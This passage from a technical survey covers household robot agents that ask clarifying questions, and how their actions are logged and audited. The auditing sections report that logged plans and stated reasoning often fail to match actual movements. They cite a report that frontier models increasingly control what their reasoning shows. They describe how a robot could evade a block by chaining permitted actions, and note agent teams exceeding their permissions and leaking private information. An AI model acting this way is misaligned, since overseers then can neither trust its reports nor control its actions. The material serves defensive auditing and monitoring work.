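| Chooses by the entropy rule | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

The test used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so gaps of two or three points between the last rows could be due to chance. The improvement over the basic agent is more convincing, and it also appeared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose average success rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

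When both kinds of uncertainty are high, this method asks first, because what to look for may depend on what the user wants. Searching the dishwasher for the blue cup is pointless if the user wants the white one. Wang and colleagues recommend the opposite order for Thea, with a question as the last resort. The better order depends on the cost of looking. Suppose a question costs 2, a look costs 0.5, and there is a 30% chance that the look makes the question unnecessary, perhaps because one cup has a name on it. Looking first then costs 0.5 + 0.7 · 2 = 1.9 on average, slightly less than asking at once. In general, a robot that would otherwise ask should look first if

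cost of the look < chance that it settles the matter × cost of the question

Turning the camera often meets this condition, but opening five cupboards rarely does. A database lookup also changes nothing, whereas a robot has to open a drawer to look inside it and needs permission to look inside someone's bag.

Much of the evidence for these rules comes from outside robotics. The three 2026 studies in the table used no physical robots. Thea ran on physical robots, but only in demonstrations that did not measure how well it chose when to ask.

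| Study | Rule | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Conformal threshold | Simulated and physical robots |
| Lidard and colleagues | Conformal threshold with several risk limits | Simulated and physical robots |
| Matsnev | Prompted score for unclear requests | Text household simulation; online shopping |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Value of information | Text household simulation; factual questions |
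| Li and colleagues | Entropy rule for asking or checking | Customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms |

In those three studies, simulated users or the test software supplied the missing information. A real user may misunderstand the question, answer "the usual one" or not answer at all. The designer also chooses the penalty for asking a question, and each interruption probably bothers the user more than the last.

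The value-of-information rule is a reasonable starting point for the kitchen robot, because it is easy to estimate roughly how much a wrong cup or an interruption would bother the user. The robot first checks its saved answers and looks at the counter. If it sees both cups and has no record of whose they are, it is 50% confident, below the 80% threshold, so it asks "blue or white?" If the user replied "blue" yesterday, it can bring the blue cup and mention this in a notice, so the user can correct it.

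## Training and testing agents that ask questions

A designer can also train the model to decide when to ask. Training requires many ambiguous requests, someone to answer the questions, and a reward for asking well. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides all three in simulation for a task called Ask-to-Act, which closely resembles the kitchen example.

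### The Ask-to-Act task

A robot starts at a random place in a simulated home and receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." The home contains several cups, which may differ in colour, location, size or a combination of these, and the user wants a particular one. The robot sees only its own camera image, so it has to find the cups before it can ask a sensible question about them.

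At each step, the model either picks one of 116 predefined skills, such as `pick(apple)` or `navigate(coffee table)`, or asks a question. The simulator supplies the low-level movements for every skill. The model can ask only three kinds of yes/no question, about an object's attributes ("Is it the red cup?"), location or size, although the researchers call the question action open-ended. A language model that knows the target object answers as the simulated user. Because there are so few kinds of question, the researchers could work out the answers and the rewards for questions before training.

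### How the training works

The agent is LLaVA-OneVision, a small open vision-language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning:

1. A separate language model, Llama-3, reads a text description of the whole home, the instruction and the target object. It lists the subgoals and all the best sequences of questions for identifying the target.
2. The agent acts in 63 training homes, with 192 copies of the simulator running in parallel.
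3. After each step, the software compares the agent's action with Llama-3's lists and calculates a reward.
4. The training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. This continues for 50 million steps.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task completed | +10 |
| Subgoal reached | +2.5 |
| Useful question | A share of 1 point; for example, 0.33 if the task needs three questions |
| Question beyond the budget | −0.05 |
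| Every step | −0.01 |

The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that can identify the target.

The researchers also had to correct for the length of questions. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer actions tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token skill name has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token question has a probability of 0.35. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens removes this bias against asking.

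### Results and limits

The table shows success rates in 20 homes that the agent had not seen in training. The "new tasks" also required more questions than the training tasks. The last column compares the number of questions the agent asked with the minimum needed.

| Agent | Familiar kinds of task | New tasks | Questions relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a complete text description of the home | 56.1% | 47.3% | 3.2 / 2.3 |
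| The same, with worked examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with examples and a description of only what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Small model trained to imitate about 40,000 successful episodes | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Small model with reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| The same, without the question action | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 / 0 |
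| Random choice among the candidates, then a perfect delivery | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |

The trained agent did far better than the other agents that had to explore the home. Without its questions, it did no better than picking an object at random. GPT-4o did even better when it had examples and a complete description, so its main difficulty in the other conditions was probably finding and keeping track of objects. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody has shown whether a current model would need this training.

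Ramrakhya and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the questions are restricted. The agent can't ask "Which cup would you like?", and the user can't answer "Neither, I meant my glass." If the agent could ask open questions, a language model would have to answer and reward them over tens of millions of training steps. The model's rewards would probably be less accurate, and the researchers don't know how accurate the rewards need to be.

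Unreliable skills also limit agents that ask questions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) tested agents that resolve vague commands through dialogue and then move a physical robot. A single network trained for both dialogue and movement succeeded 82.7% of the time, while a language model that called high-level action primitives succeeded 8.6% of the time. The two systems differ in many ways, but good questions don't help much if the robot then fails to carry out the task.

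### How the reward leads to too many or too few questions

The trained agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed, despite a penalty for every question over budget, because the penalties were small compared with the reward of 10 for success. An extra question incurs a penalty of 0.05, plus 0.01 for the step. It also delays the reward, which lowers its value by at most 0.1 because training discounts rewards by 1% per step. The total loss is at most 0.16, so a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points. With the penalties used earlier for the kitchen robot (10 for the wrong cup and 2 for a question), it would have to raise that chance by 20 points.

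Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents with budgets of one, two and four questions above the minimum. Agents with larger budgets succeeded more often but asked more questions. A budget can also be a hard limit. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that help the same person over several days, and its agent can't ask anything once it has used up its budget. This prevents endless questions, but the agent then has to guess even when a mistake would be serious.

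Rewarding questions directly can also encourage agents to ask too many. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains agents for database and software tasks with a reward of 0.3 for a relevant question and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. The expected reward is therefore positive for any question with more than a 25% chance of being relevant. An agent that asks all such questions could ask up to three pointless ones for every useful one, which may be acceptable to a programmer at a keyboard but less so to a robot's user.

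Rewarding only the result doesn't teach an agent to ask useful questions. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only completed tasks, the agent never asked and never succeeded, probably because it hardly ever reached the reward by chance. When they rewarded subgoals but not questions, the agent learned to ask but not which questions to ask. It asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded only 34.9% of the time, about as often as an agent choosing at random.

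The agent trained by imitation asked too few questions. On the new tasks, it asked 0.8 times the minimum number, perhaps because its training examples came from tasks that needed fewer questions.

### Measuring whether an agent asks well

Success rates can't distinguish an agent that asks well from one that guesses luckily. At least four measures are needed:

- **Success:** the share of episodes in which the right object ends up in the right place.
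- **Questions per episode:** all questions, whether useful or not.
- **Asking when needed:** the share of ambiguous cases in which the agent asked.
- **Asking needlessly:** the share of clear cases in which the agent asked.

The last measure requires clear requests, and Ask-to-Act appears to have none, because its question ratio divides by the minimum number of questions, which can't be zero. The household test by Matsnev mixes clear and unclear tasks. Its published results imply that GPT-5.1 asked needlessly in about 3% of clear tasks and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp in about 66%. The higher threshold that almost stopped GPT-5.1 from asking improved DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek then asked needlessly in 24% of clear tasks and still asked in 98% of unclear ones, and its success rate rose by about 12 percentage points, to 34.8%.

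In this hypothetical test, two robots each handle 50 ambiguous and 50 clear requests for a cup. One useful question settles an ambiguous request, and a robot that doesn't ask about it guesses right half the time.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 85% | 85% |
| Useful questions | 48 | 24 |
| Redundant questions | 52 | 2 |
| Missed questions | 2 | 26 |
| Questions per episode | 1.00 | 0.26 |
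| Asked when needed | 96% | 48% |
| Asked needlessly | 60% | 4% |
| Brought the wrong cup | 1 | 13 |
| Chose the right cup but failed to deliver it | 14 | 2 |

Robot A's redundant questions included 30 about requests that were already clear and 22 about things it already knew. It needs a higher penalty for asking questions and better grasping. Robot B handles cups well but needs to ask more often. Training both robots on success alone would hide this difference.

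Single scores that combine success and questions can disagree about which robot is better. He and colleagues define Clarification Utility as

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

If each request counts as one step, robot A scores 0.43 and robot B scores 0.67. But this measure penalizes every question, including necessary ones. With two equally likely cups, a robot that always guesses scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and one that always asks and is always right scores 1 / 2 = 0.5, so asking does not raise the score.

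*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) instead penalizes wrong decisions. An agent loses 1 point for asking about a clear instruction and 5 for acting on an ambiguous one, but none for asking a necessary question. The penalties apply only to the first decision about each request, so they ignore repeated questions. Under this scoring, robot A loses 30 + 10 = 40 points and robot B loses 2 + 130 = 132, which reverses their ranking. A designer should therefore report the separate counts along with any combined score.

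Derner's losses also cover requests that a robot should refuse. Refusing a clear instruction has a loss of 4 points, and carrying out an unsafe one has a loss of 20. A method that chooses the action with the lowest expected loss had an average loss of 0.28 points per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. The test evaluated three small models' decisions in text, without a robot.

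### Benchmarks with ambiguous requests

Several benchmarks ask a robot to find one particular object among similar ones. In CoIN-Bench, the robot hears only a category, such as "Find the cabinet", and explores a scanned home. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, compared three ways of asking on 831 of its episodes:

| How the robot asks | Success | Questions | Length of the user's answers |
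|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about each candidate as it appears | 10.5% | 1.2 | 110 tokens |
| Open questions after collecting several candidates | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460 tokens |
| Yes/no questions that divide the collected candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4 tokens |

With the third method, the agent looks for a feature that only some candidates have, such as a television on top, so one answer can rule out several cabinets. With the first method, the agent often settles on a similar object it encounters early, so the timing of a question matters as well as its content.

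Success rates are low throughout, mostly for reasons unrelated to questions. In 436 of the third method's 634 failures, the target was never among the candidates the robot had collected. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) tests the questions separately by removing navigation. The agent reads a description of the target and sees a series of images. For each image, it either says whether the object is the target or asks a question first. The images of wrong objects are edited copies of views from scanned homes, with a different sofa colour, for example. The target comes last and a wrong decision ends the episode, so an agent that always answers "no" fails on the last image.

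Other benchmarks test whether a question was necessary or how much effort it required from the user. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) includes clear instructions that only look ambiguous. A kitchen equivalent would be "put the cups away" when there are two cups and the user means both. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) sets different penalties for questions about an object's appearance, its region, the route and whether the robot has found the right object. The penalties come from records of people helping each other navigate. Without penalties, an agent could raise its success rate by repeatedly asking for directions.

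### Remembering answers

If the user drinks from the same cup every day, the robot shouldn't have to ask every day which cup to use. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the user switches to another cup. After n days, a saved answer is still right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below the kitchen robot's 80% threshold on day 23. The robot can therefore go 22 days without asking, or longer if the user confirms the answer by accepting a cup during that time.

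Real memory systems are much less reliable. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, gave agents instructions that identified a target only through earlier conversations. Their system, POLAR, stores short facts about each object and summaries of earlier searches. The table shows success rates with GPT-5.

| Test | No history | Full record of earlier episodes | POLAR |
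|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier episode identifies the target | 8.3% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Similar objects are present | 25.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| The user's habits or the object have changed | 4.6% | 7.7% | 13.5% |

History clearly helped in the first test, but organising it added nothing there. POLAR's lead in the second row may not mean much, since rates of 25.0% and 37.5% could come from as few as eight episodes. Even with POLAR, GPT-5 had the most trouble with changed habits. An agent that finds two conflicting memories should ask the user, but these agents had no action for asking questions.

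He et al. gave agents in simulated homes a memory and the ability to ask questions, with 12 decisions a day. Agents trained to choose between asking and acting often asked in uncertain stages and relied more on the history once it became informative. The history was less useful when the person or the home changed from day to day. An agent prompted with a few examples also achieved high accuracy, but it asked more often than any other agent.

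A robot can also remember things it shouldn't. *CarryOn* (2026) instructs its model to save only facts that will still be true in future sessions, so "I don't want meat today" must not become a lasting preference. It also keeps a separate file for each user and tells the planner to apply only the facts saved for the person making the request. It can store a reference picture of an owned object, which would let the kitchen robot recognise the blue cup after someone moves it.

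Testing an agent over many sessions should show whether memory helps. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a study of agents without bodies, compares agents with and without memory over 20 sessions on task success, user effort and conversation length. A household robot needs the same comparison, including sessions after a user's preference has changed.

### Simulated users and real people

The simulated user in Ask-to-Act answers every question immediately and correctly, and never gets annoyed. Some are even more helpful. In Matsnev's test, the user answers any request to clarify an unclear task with the complete original instruction, so a vague question works as well as a precise one.

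*OntoPlan* (2026) compared a fixed automatic reply with replies from a user on ten ambiguous household instructions. In one, the robot had to return some coffee cups from the living room to where they came from. It asked where in the living room they had been, and the user corrected it by saying they belonged in a kitchen. The robot succeeded with this reply but not with the automatic one. A user who could only answer yes or no couldn't have given this correction either.

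Wrong answers do the most damage when the robot relies completely on each one. Kwon and colleagues tested a method that can't recover a target once a wrong answer has ruled it out. When they reversed 10% of the simulated user's yes/no answers, success fell from 23.7% to 19.9%, and when they reversed 20%, it fell to 17.1%. This is roughly what one would expect, since if two answers both have to be right, a 10% error rate leaves 81% of the original successes, for a success rate of 19.2%. When the simulated user instead replied "I don't know" to 20% of questions, success fell only to 21.2%, but the robot asked 2.8 questions on average instead of 2.2.

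The same researchers had 20 people answer both kinds of question. The median response time was 2.7 seconds for yes/no questions and 9.3 seconds for open ones, and all 20 people preferred yes/no. Three yes/no questions therefore take about as long to answer as one open question, so a robot that needs four or five yes/no questions might do better to ask "Which one?" In a second study, 14 of 20 people preferred to get the questions all at once rather than spread over the search.

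The simulated user wrote long descriptions in reply to open questions, while 89.1% of these people's answers had at most three words. An agent that depends on long descriptions could therefore do much worse in a real home. Yes/no questions avoid this mismatch, although their answers can still be a matter of opinion, such as whether a cabinet is light brown. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) therefore chooses questions based on both how easily people can answer them and how much they narrow the choice.

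The largest comparisons of simulated users with real people come from customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that using a different model to play the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, as large as many differences between agents. Compared with real people in four countries, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

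A simulated user can also fail to play its assigned role. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), the most common failure of this kind hardly affects the agent's reward, so a designer won't notice it from the scores. The problem is worse in training, where the agent can adapt to the simulated user's habits.

Real people can't take part in 50 million training steps, so simulated users will remain necessary. But a designer can have them sometimes answer late, answer wrongly or not answer at all. A trial with a few people in real households can then show how often the kitchen robot's questions get a usable answer, and how soon people tell it to stop asking.

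## Recording and checking actions so that behaviour can be audited

Suppose that during such a trial, the user finds the blue cup in pieces on the kitchen floor. To explain it, somebody has to audit the robot, which means reconstructing what it did, what information it acted on and who had permitted it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditing from auditability and accountability. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. It is accountable if an auditor can decide whether it followed its rules and, if it didn't, who was responsible. They argue that a system can't be accountable unless it is auditable.

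The design of the action space affects how hard an agent is to audit, because the simplest log lists the model's actions in the form in which the model chose them.

### One broken cup in four records

The user had said that the blue cup, `cup_2`, was theirs. The robot picked it up and swung its arm towards a tray on its base, but the cup hit an open cupboard door, slipped out of the gripper and broke. The auditor doesn't know any of this yet. The table shows what a log of the model's actions would contain at four levels.

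| Level | Entry just before the cup broke | What an auditor can learn from it | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint target | `move_joints(0.62, −0.31, 0.05, −1.90, 0.02, 1.70, 0.78)`, one of 40 similar entries | The posture the model commanded at each moment | Which object the gripper held, what it hit, and what the movement was for |
| Absolute pose | `move_to(0.35, 0.40, 0.22, pointing down)` | Where the gripper was supposed to end up | The path, the object, the collision and the purpose |
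| Named skill | `place(cup_2, tray)`, with the result `object_lost` | Which cup the model meant to move, where to, and that the attempt failed | Whether the gripper really held `cup_2`, the path and the collision |
| Latent code | `code 8214` | Which code the model chose, and when | Everything else |

The auditor can calculate the gripper's intended path from the joint targets and the dimensions of the arm, and compare it with a map of the kitchen. But the arm may have lagged behind its targets or stopped early, so the auditor also needs the measured joint angles to see how it moved. A jump in the force on the wrist shows when the impact happened, but the auditor needs video to see that the cupboard door was open.

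With pose commands, the controller chose the path, and the auditor may be able to reproduce that path by running the same version of the controller from the same starting posture. This requires a saved copy of the controller's obstacle map and, if the controller makes random choices, the random numbers it used. The auditor can also check whether the map included the open door.

The skill call is the easiest entry to read, but `object_lost` could result from a weak grasp, a collision or a person bumping into the arm, and responsibility would differ in each case.

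To interpret a latent code, the auditor has to rerun the decoder with the same network weights, images and random numbers. At best this recovers the commanded movement, which a joint-level log already contains. Some latent representations are more informative. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning as a Distribution* that when several plans are valid, a network that compresses its decision into a single representation hides the alternatives. Their network represents a range of possible plans, which can differ in the object, grasp or route used. By steering this representation, they raised the share of runs that followed a request from 48% to 94%. A log of such plans might show an auditor what else the robot could have done.

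None of the four entries contains the user's permission. For that, the auditor needs the messages.

### Recording purpose and movement together

Skill calls record an intention in readable form, whereas an auditor reading low-level logs of movement has to guess its purpose. If the agent writes a program, a person or a checking tool can read it before the robot moves, but they can't check the destination of `go_to(place)` in advance if the program calculates `place` while running. The text also doesn't show what happened during a run. The earlier program for fetching the cup has the same text whether the first grasp works, the second one works or both fail. The software therefore has to log every function call as it runs, with its arguments and return value, so that the auditor can see which branches the program took.

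A designer can record several levels and link them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, do this for software agents with spans. A span is a record of one operation with its start, end and status, plus a link to the operation that led to it. For the broken cup, linked spans could look like this:

```text
reply 17    purpose: put the blue cup on the tray
  call 41     place(cup_2, tray)        14:02:28.1 to 14:02:31.9   object_lost
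    move 42     to (0.35, 0.40, 0.22)     14:02:28.3 to 14:02:31.6   stopped: contact
      joint samples 2830 to 3160
```

An auditor can follow the links from an action's purpose down to the joint angles at the moment of contact, or from an odd movement up to the decision behind it.

Storage is a problem only for video. Sixteen sensor values of four bytes each, recorded 100 times per second, take up about 23 MB per hour. Video at two megabits per second takes up 900 MB per hour and also raises a privacy concern, because it records everyone in the kitchen. One compromise is to keep the sensor values and the images the model received, and to save continuous video only for the minute around a failure, collision or complaint.

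### Whether the movement matches the logged words

A skill call is good evidence of what the robot did only if the controller did what the call names. A conventional controller calculates a grasp from the position of `cup_2`, so if the robot grasps the wrong cup, it has usually confused the two cups or misjudged their positions. When GPT-6 Astra controlled arms directly, it also nearly always moved towards the object it had named. A VLA chooses the movement from both the image and the instruction, and the image can lead it to act on a different object from the one named.

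*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the scene the same but naming a different object in the instruction, one that the robot could also see and reach. The study covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two related models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn by predicting video.

| Model and setting | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
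|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Simple classifiers could identify the object named in the new instruction from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy, but the instruction rarely determined what the arm did. This is probably because robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a network can learn to recognise the task from the scene. A VLA trained on many different instructions per scene might do much better.

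A log of instructions can look reliable to an auditor even when the robot doesn't follow them. If the user wants the blue cup nine times out of ten and the robot always takes the blue cup, the logged instruction matches the movement 90% of the time. It fails to match whenever the user wants the white cup, and somebody is likely to read the log in those cases because the robot took the wrong cup.

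Written plans can be just as misleading. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, studied a system in which one network planned a series of target positions and another moved the arm. They erased each planned position by replacing it with the arm's starting position for that stretch. This changed the movement only 0.6% as much as redrawing the random noise that the second network uses, and task success didn't fall. The second network also received the images and the instruction, and evidently relied on those instead. After a redesign made the second network use the planned positions, erasing them lowered success on long tasks by 7.4 percentage points. A designer can therefore make the arm's movements depend on the plan, but has to test for that dependence.

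In another small VLA, the written plan did affect the movement. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports that success fell from 100% to 60% when the researchers emptied the plan, and to 55% when they replaced it with a plan for a different task. In that 55% of episodes, the robot completed its original task while its log contained a plan for another one.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make a similar distinction for stated reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the action and faithful if it reflects how the network chose the action. On 200 scenes, they compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, it often planned better trajectories even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. Agreement between reasoning and action is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, because the network may have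 reached the action some other way.

A stronger test is to change the circumstance an agent gives as its reason and check whether its action changes. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the researchers remove the tree from the image. In the kitchen, a designer can put both cups on the counter, change only the user's answer from "blue" to "white", and count how often the gripper changes its target.

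The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Auditors should therefore treat logged reasoning as the model's own account and check it against images and sensor readings.

### Checks before an action runs

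A log helps only after something has gone wrong, so the software can also check each action before it runs and record the result in the log. The simplest checks are whether the robot is allowed to use the action, whether the arguments are within limits, and whether a person has to confirm it first. In Thea, the robot software by Wang and colleagues, a single movement of the base can cover between 3 and 80 cm or turn the robot by 3 to 30 degrees. Such limits apply to each call, so ten permitted movements can still take the robot eight metres.

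An audit needs to check the object of an action as well as its name, because the harm often depends on the object. If the user has asked for `cup_2`, then `pick(cup_1)` is a permitted action on the wrong cup. HarnessAudit, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built to audit software agents, includes 3,094 rules about the scope of an action. About half cover calls that apply a suitable tool to the wrong record, customer or file.

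Checking every tool call can be fast. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program that pauses each call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Some of these researchers also developed Aegis. The calls were things like database queries, so results for a robot could differ.

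Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many calls. At 1.2% per call, a task with 19 calls has a 20% chance of at least one. The delay from each check is negligible when a model takes several seconds to reply, but it matters for a legged robot that needs 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The slowest 1% of Aegis's checks took at least 23 milliseconds. Such checks therefore belong at the level of skills, with limits on speed and force built into the fast controller below.

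If a VLA produces the movement, the software can check the predicted result instead of the command. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their VLA's written plans were always right on familiar tasks and that most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. Their software generates ten candidate movements and simulates each one. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot runs the first movement that matches. When the background and camera position changed, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, though this was over 17 percentage points more than with the next-best method. The check needs a good simulation of the scene, which doesn't exist for most kitchens, and the vision-language model sometimes misjudged fine contact between gripper and object.

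When a person has to confirm an action, they should see the exact call and a current image. If the agent only asks "May I continue?", the person has little basis for judging the action, and an auditor can learn little from the logged "yes". Confirmation works best when reserved for a few serious actions, since a person who has to approve every step will probably stop reading the requests.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

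A robot might be allowed to put a towel on the stove and to turn the stove on. Each call passes a check on its own, but together they can start a fire. A robot can also get round a refusal by combining calls that each pass. If the software blocks `open(bag_1)` because the user hasn't agreed, the robot could pick up the bag, which its rules allow, and tip out the contents.

Listing the dangerous combinations of skills isn't practical, because 70 skills make 4,900 ordered pairs and 343,000 sequences of three, before counting the objects involved. It's easier to write rules about states of the world, such as "nothing flammable is on the stove while the stove is on" or "nothing leaves the bag without permission". Before each action, the software predicts the resulting state and blocks the action if that state breaks a rule. This works for any sequence that leads to a forbidden state, but only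 if the robot's record of the scene includes the relevant objects, such as a towel on the stove.

With two robots, the software has to apply such rules to both at once. If the kitchen robot put a cup down in the doorway just before the second robot drove through it, each robot's log would look harmless on its own.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) notes that small movement errors can also make a permitted action harmful. It therefore tests whether vision-language models can recognise unsafe actions in household scenes, as a monitor would have to while the robot is moving.

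Tests on hazardous tasks suggest that the model's own caution is not a sufficient safeguard. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark of 750 tasks, some of them openly hazardous, such as putting bread on the stove and turning the stove on. The most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. Current models may refuse more often, and refusing isn't always the best response, since a robot could also do the task in a safer way.

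*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in October 2026. The best ones recognised over 90% of unsafe single actions, but making a safe plan for a long household task was much harder. Part of the difference comes from the number of hazards, since a model that notices each hazard 90% of the time will notice all five of a set of independent hazards only 59% of the time. The model must also work out what to do about them and in what order.

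*SafetyALFRED* (2026) also separates the two abilities, by asking models about hazards and then having them deal with some during a household task. *IS-Bench* (2025) likewise evaluates safety repeatedly during daily tasks. *SafetyALFRED* has the model give its reasoning, its next action and the subgoal behind that action at every step, which is worth copying in a log. The subgoal matters because a robot might switch off a microwave as part of a recipe or because there is a fork inside. A stated subgoal is only evidence of what the model wrote, so an auditor should compare it with what the robot did next.

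### Messages as evidence of permission and knowledge

Questions and answers are often the only record of what the user allowed. If the robot asked, "The cup is in your bag. May I open it?" and the user said yes, the log should contain both sentences, the time and the person who answered. This permission covers that bag on that occasion. If the model later summarises it as "the user is fine with me opening bags", the software shouldn't accept that note as permission, because it was written by the model whose behaviour is being audited. Speech recognition can mishear "no" as "go", so for serious actions the robot should repeat the request and get a second confirmation, or ask for one on a screen.

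A notice does not give the robot permission to act. In Thea's desk-tidying run, no user had asked for anything, so the robot's authority to throw away the empty bottle came from a file of tidying rules. An auditor would need to know who wrote that file and which version the robot loaded.

Messages between robots can be false. In the household simulations, agents often mentioned objects that neither agent had seen. If the log records messages such as "cup received" separately from sensor readings, an auditor can tell whether the kitchen robot released the cup because of a false message or a faulty sensor.

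The log of messages also shows who received private information. In HarnessAudit, agents working in teams mostly contacted permitted partners but often shared information those partners shouldn't have received. Teams also used tools outside their permissions more than single agents did, with average compliance scores of 0.64 for teams and 0.91 for single agents. A household robot could also share too much by telling the second robot what medicine it saw in the user's bag, when the second robot only needed to know where to collect the cup.

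### What a usable trace contains

Nian and colleagues describe an audit result as five pieces of information: the action, its context, whether it broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from changes. A missing field can make a result impossible to reach. For example, if the rule is "no opening bags without permission" and the log contains `open(bag_1)` but has no field for permissions, the auditor can't decide whether the robot broke the rule.

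The fields below combine their requirements with those of HarnessAudit and add what a physical robot needs.

| What to record | For the broken cup | What an auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number, time, sequence number, robot and role | Kitchen robot, 14:02:28.1 | The order of events across both robots |
| Everything the model received | Instruction, images, list of objects, remembered facts | Whether it knew that the door was open |
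| The action with all its arguments, the stated purpose and any rejected plans | `place(cup_2, tray)` | What the robot was trying to do |
| Rules checked and permissions given | The user's answer, "the blue one" | Whether the robot was allowed to do it |
| The result and the measured movement | Joint angles, forces, images before and after | What actually happened |
| Messages with sender, receiver and full text | The user's messages to the kitchen robot; none between the robots | Who knew what, and who asked for the action |
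| Blocked calls, retries, timeouts and takeovers by a person | None in this case | Whether the robot got round a refusal |
| Versions of the model, controller, skills and camera calibration | Controller 3.2 | How to reproduce the movement |

The second row is easy to miss. Thea, for example, replaces the camera images and scene summary before every decision, so the conversation history doesn't preserve them and the software has to save a copy each time. The arguments also matter. In one of Thea's published logs, the robot calls `pick_up` with the name "orange juice" because it had no reliable identifier for the bottle. If there had been two bottles of juice, the call alone wouldn't have shown which one the robot took.

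The log should explicitly record "none" when nothing happens, because a gap could also mean that the software failed to record an event. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, such as a request for approval, but consider the problem unsolved.

The software around the agent should write the log, not the agent itself. Liu and colleagues collect all their evidence through channels that the agents can't influence, and they load the rules for judging a run only after it has ended. This let them detect violations that didn't show in the result. With the same surrounding software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks but 0.34 for staying within its permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for permissions. The tests covered office, shopping and similar tasks, without robots. For a robot, independent evidence would include readings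 from force sensors and footage from a camera on the wall.

Someone might also change the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- The software only adds entries and never deletes or reorders them.
- Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain.
- A digital signature also lets outsiders verify the entries without trusting the system that wrote them.

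None of these levels ensures that a record is accurate. A signed reading from a faulty gripper sensor is still wrong, which is another reason to record a second source. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that robots may need requirements beyond their five. Synchronised clocks are probably one, since a camera that runs half a second behind the joint sensors can make a collision appear to follow the drop it caused.

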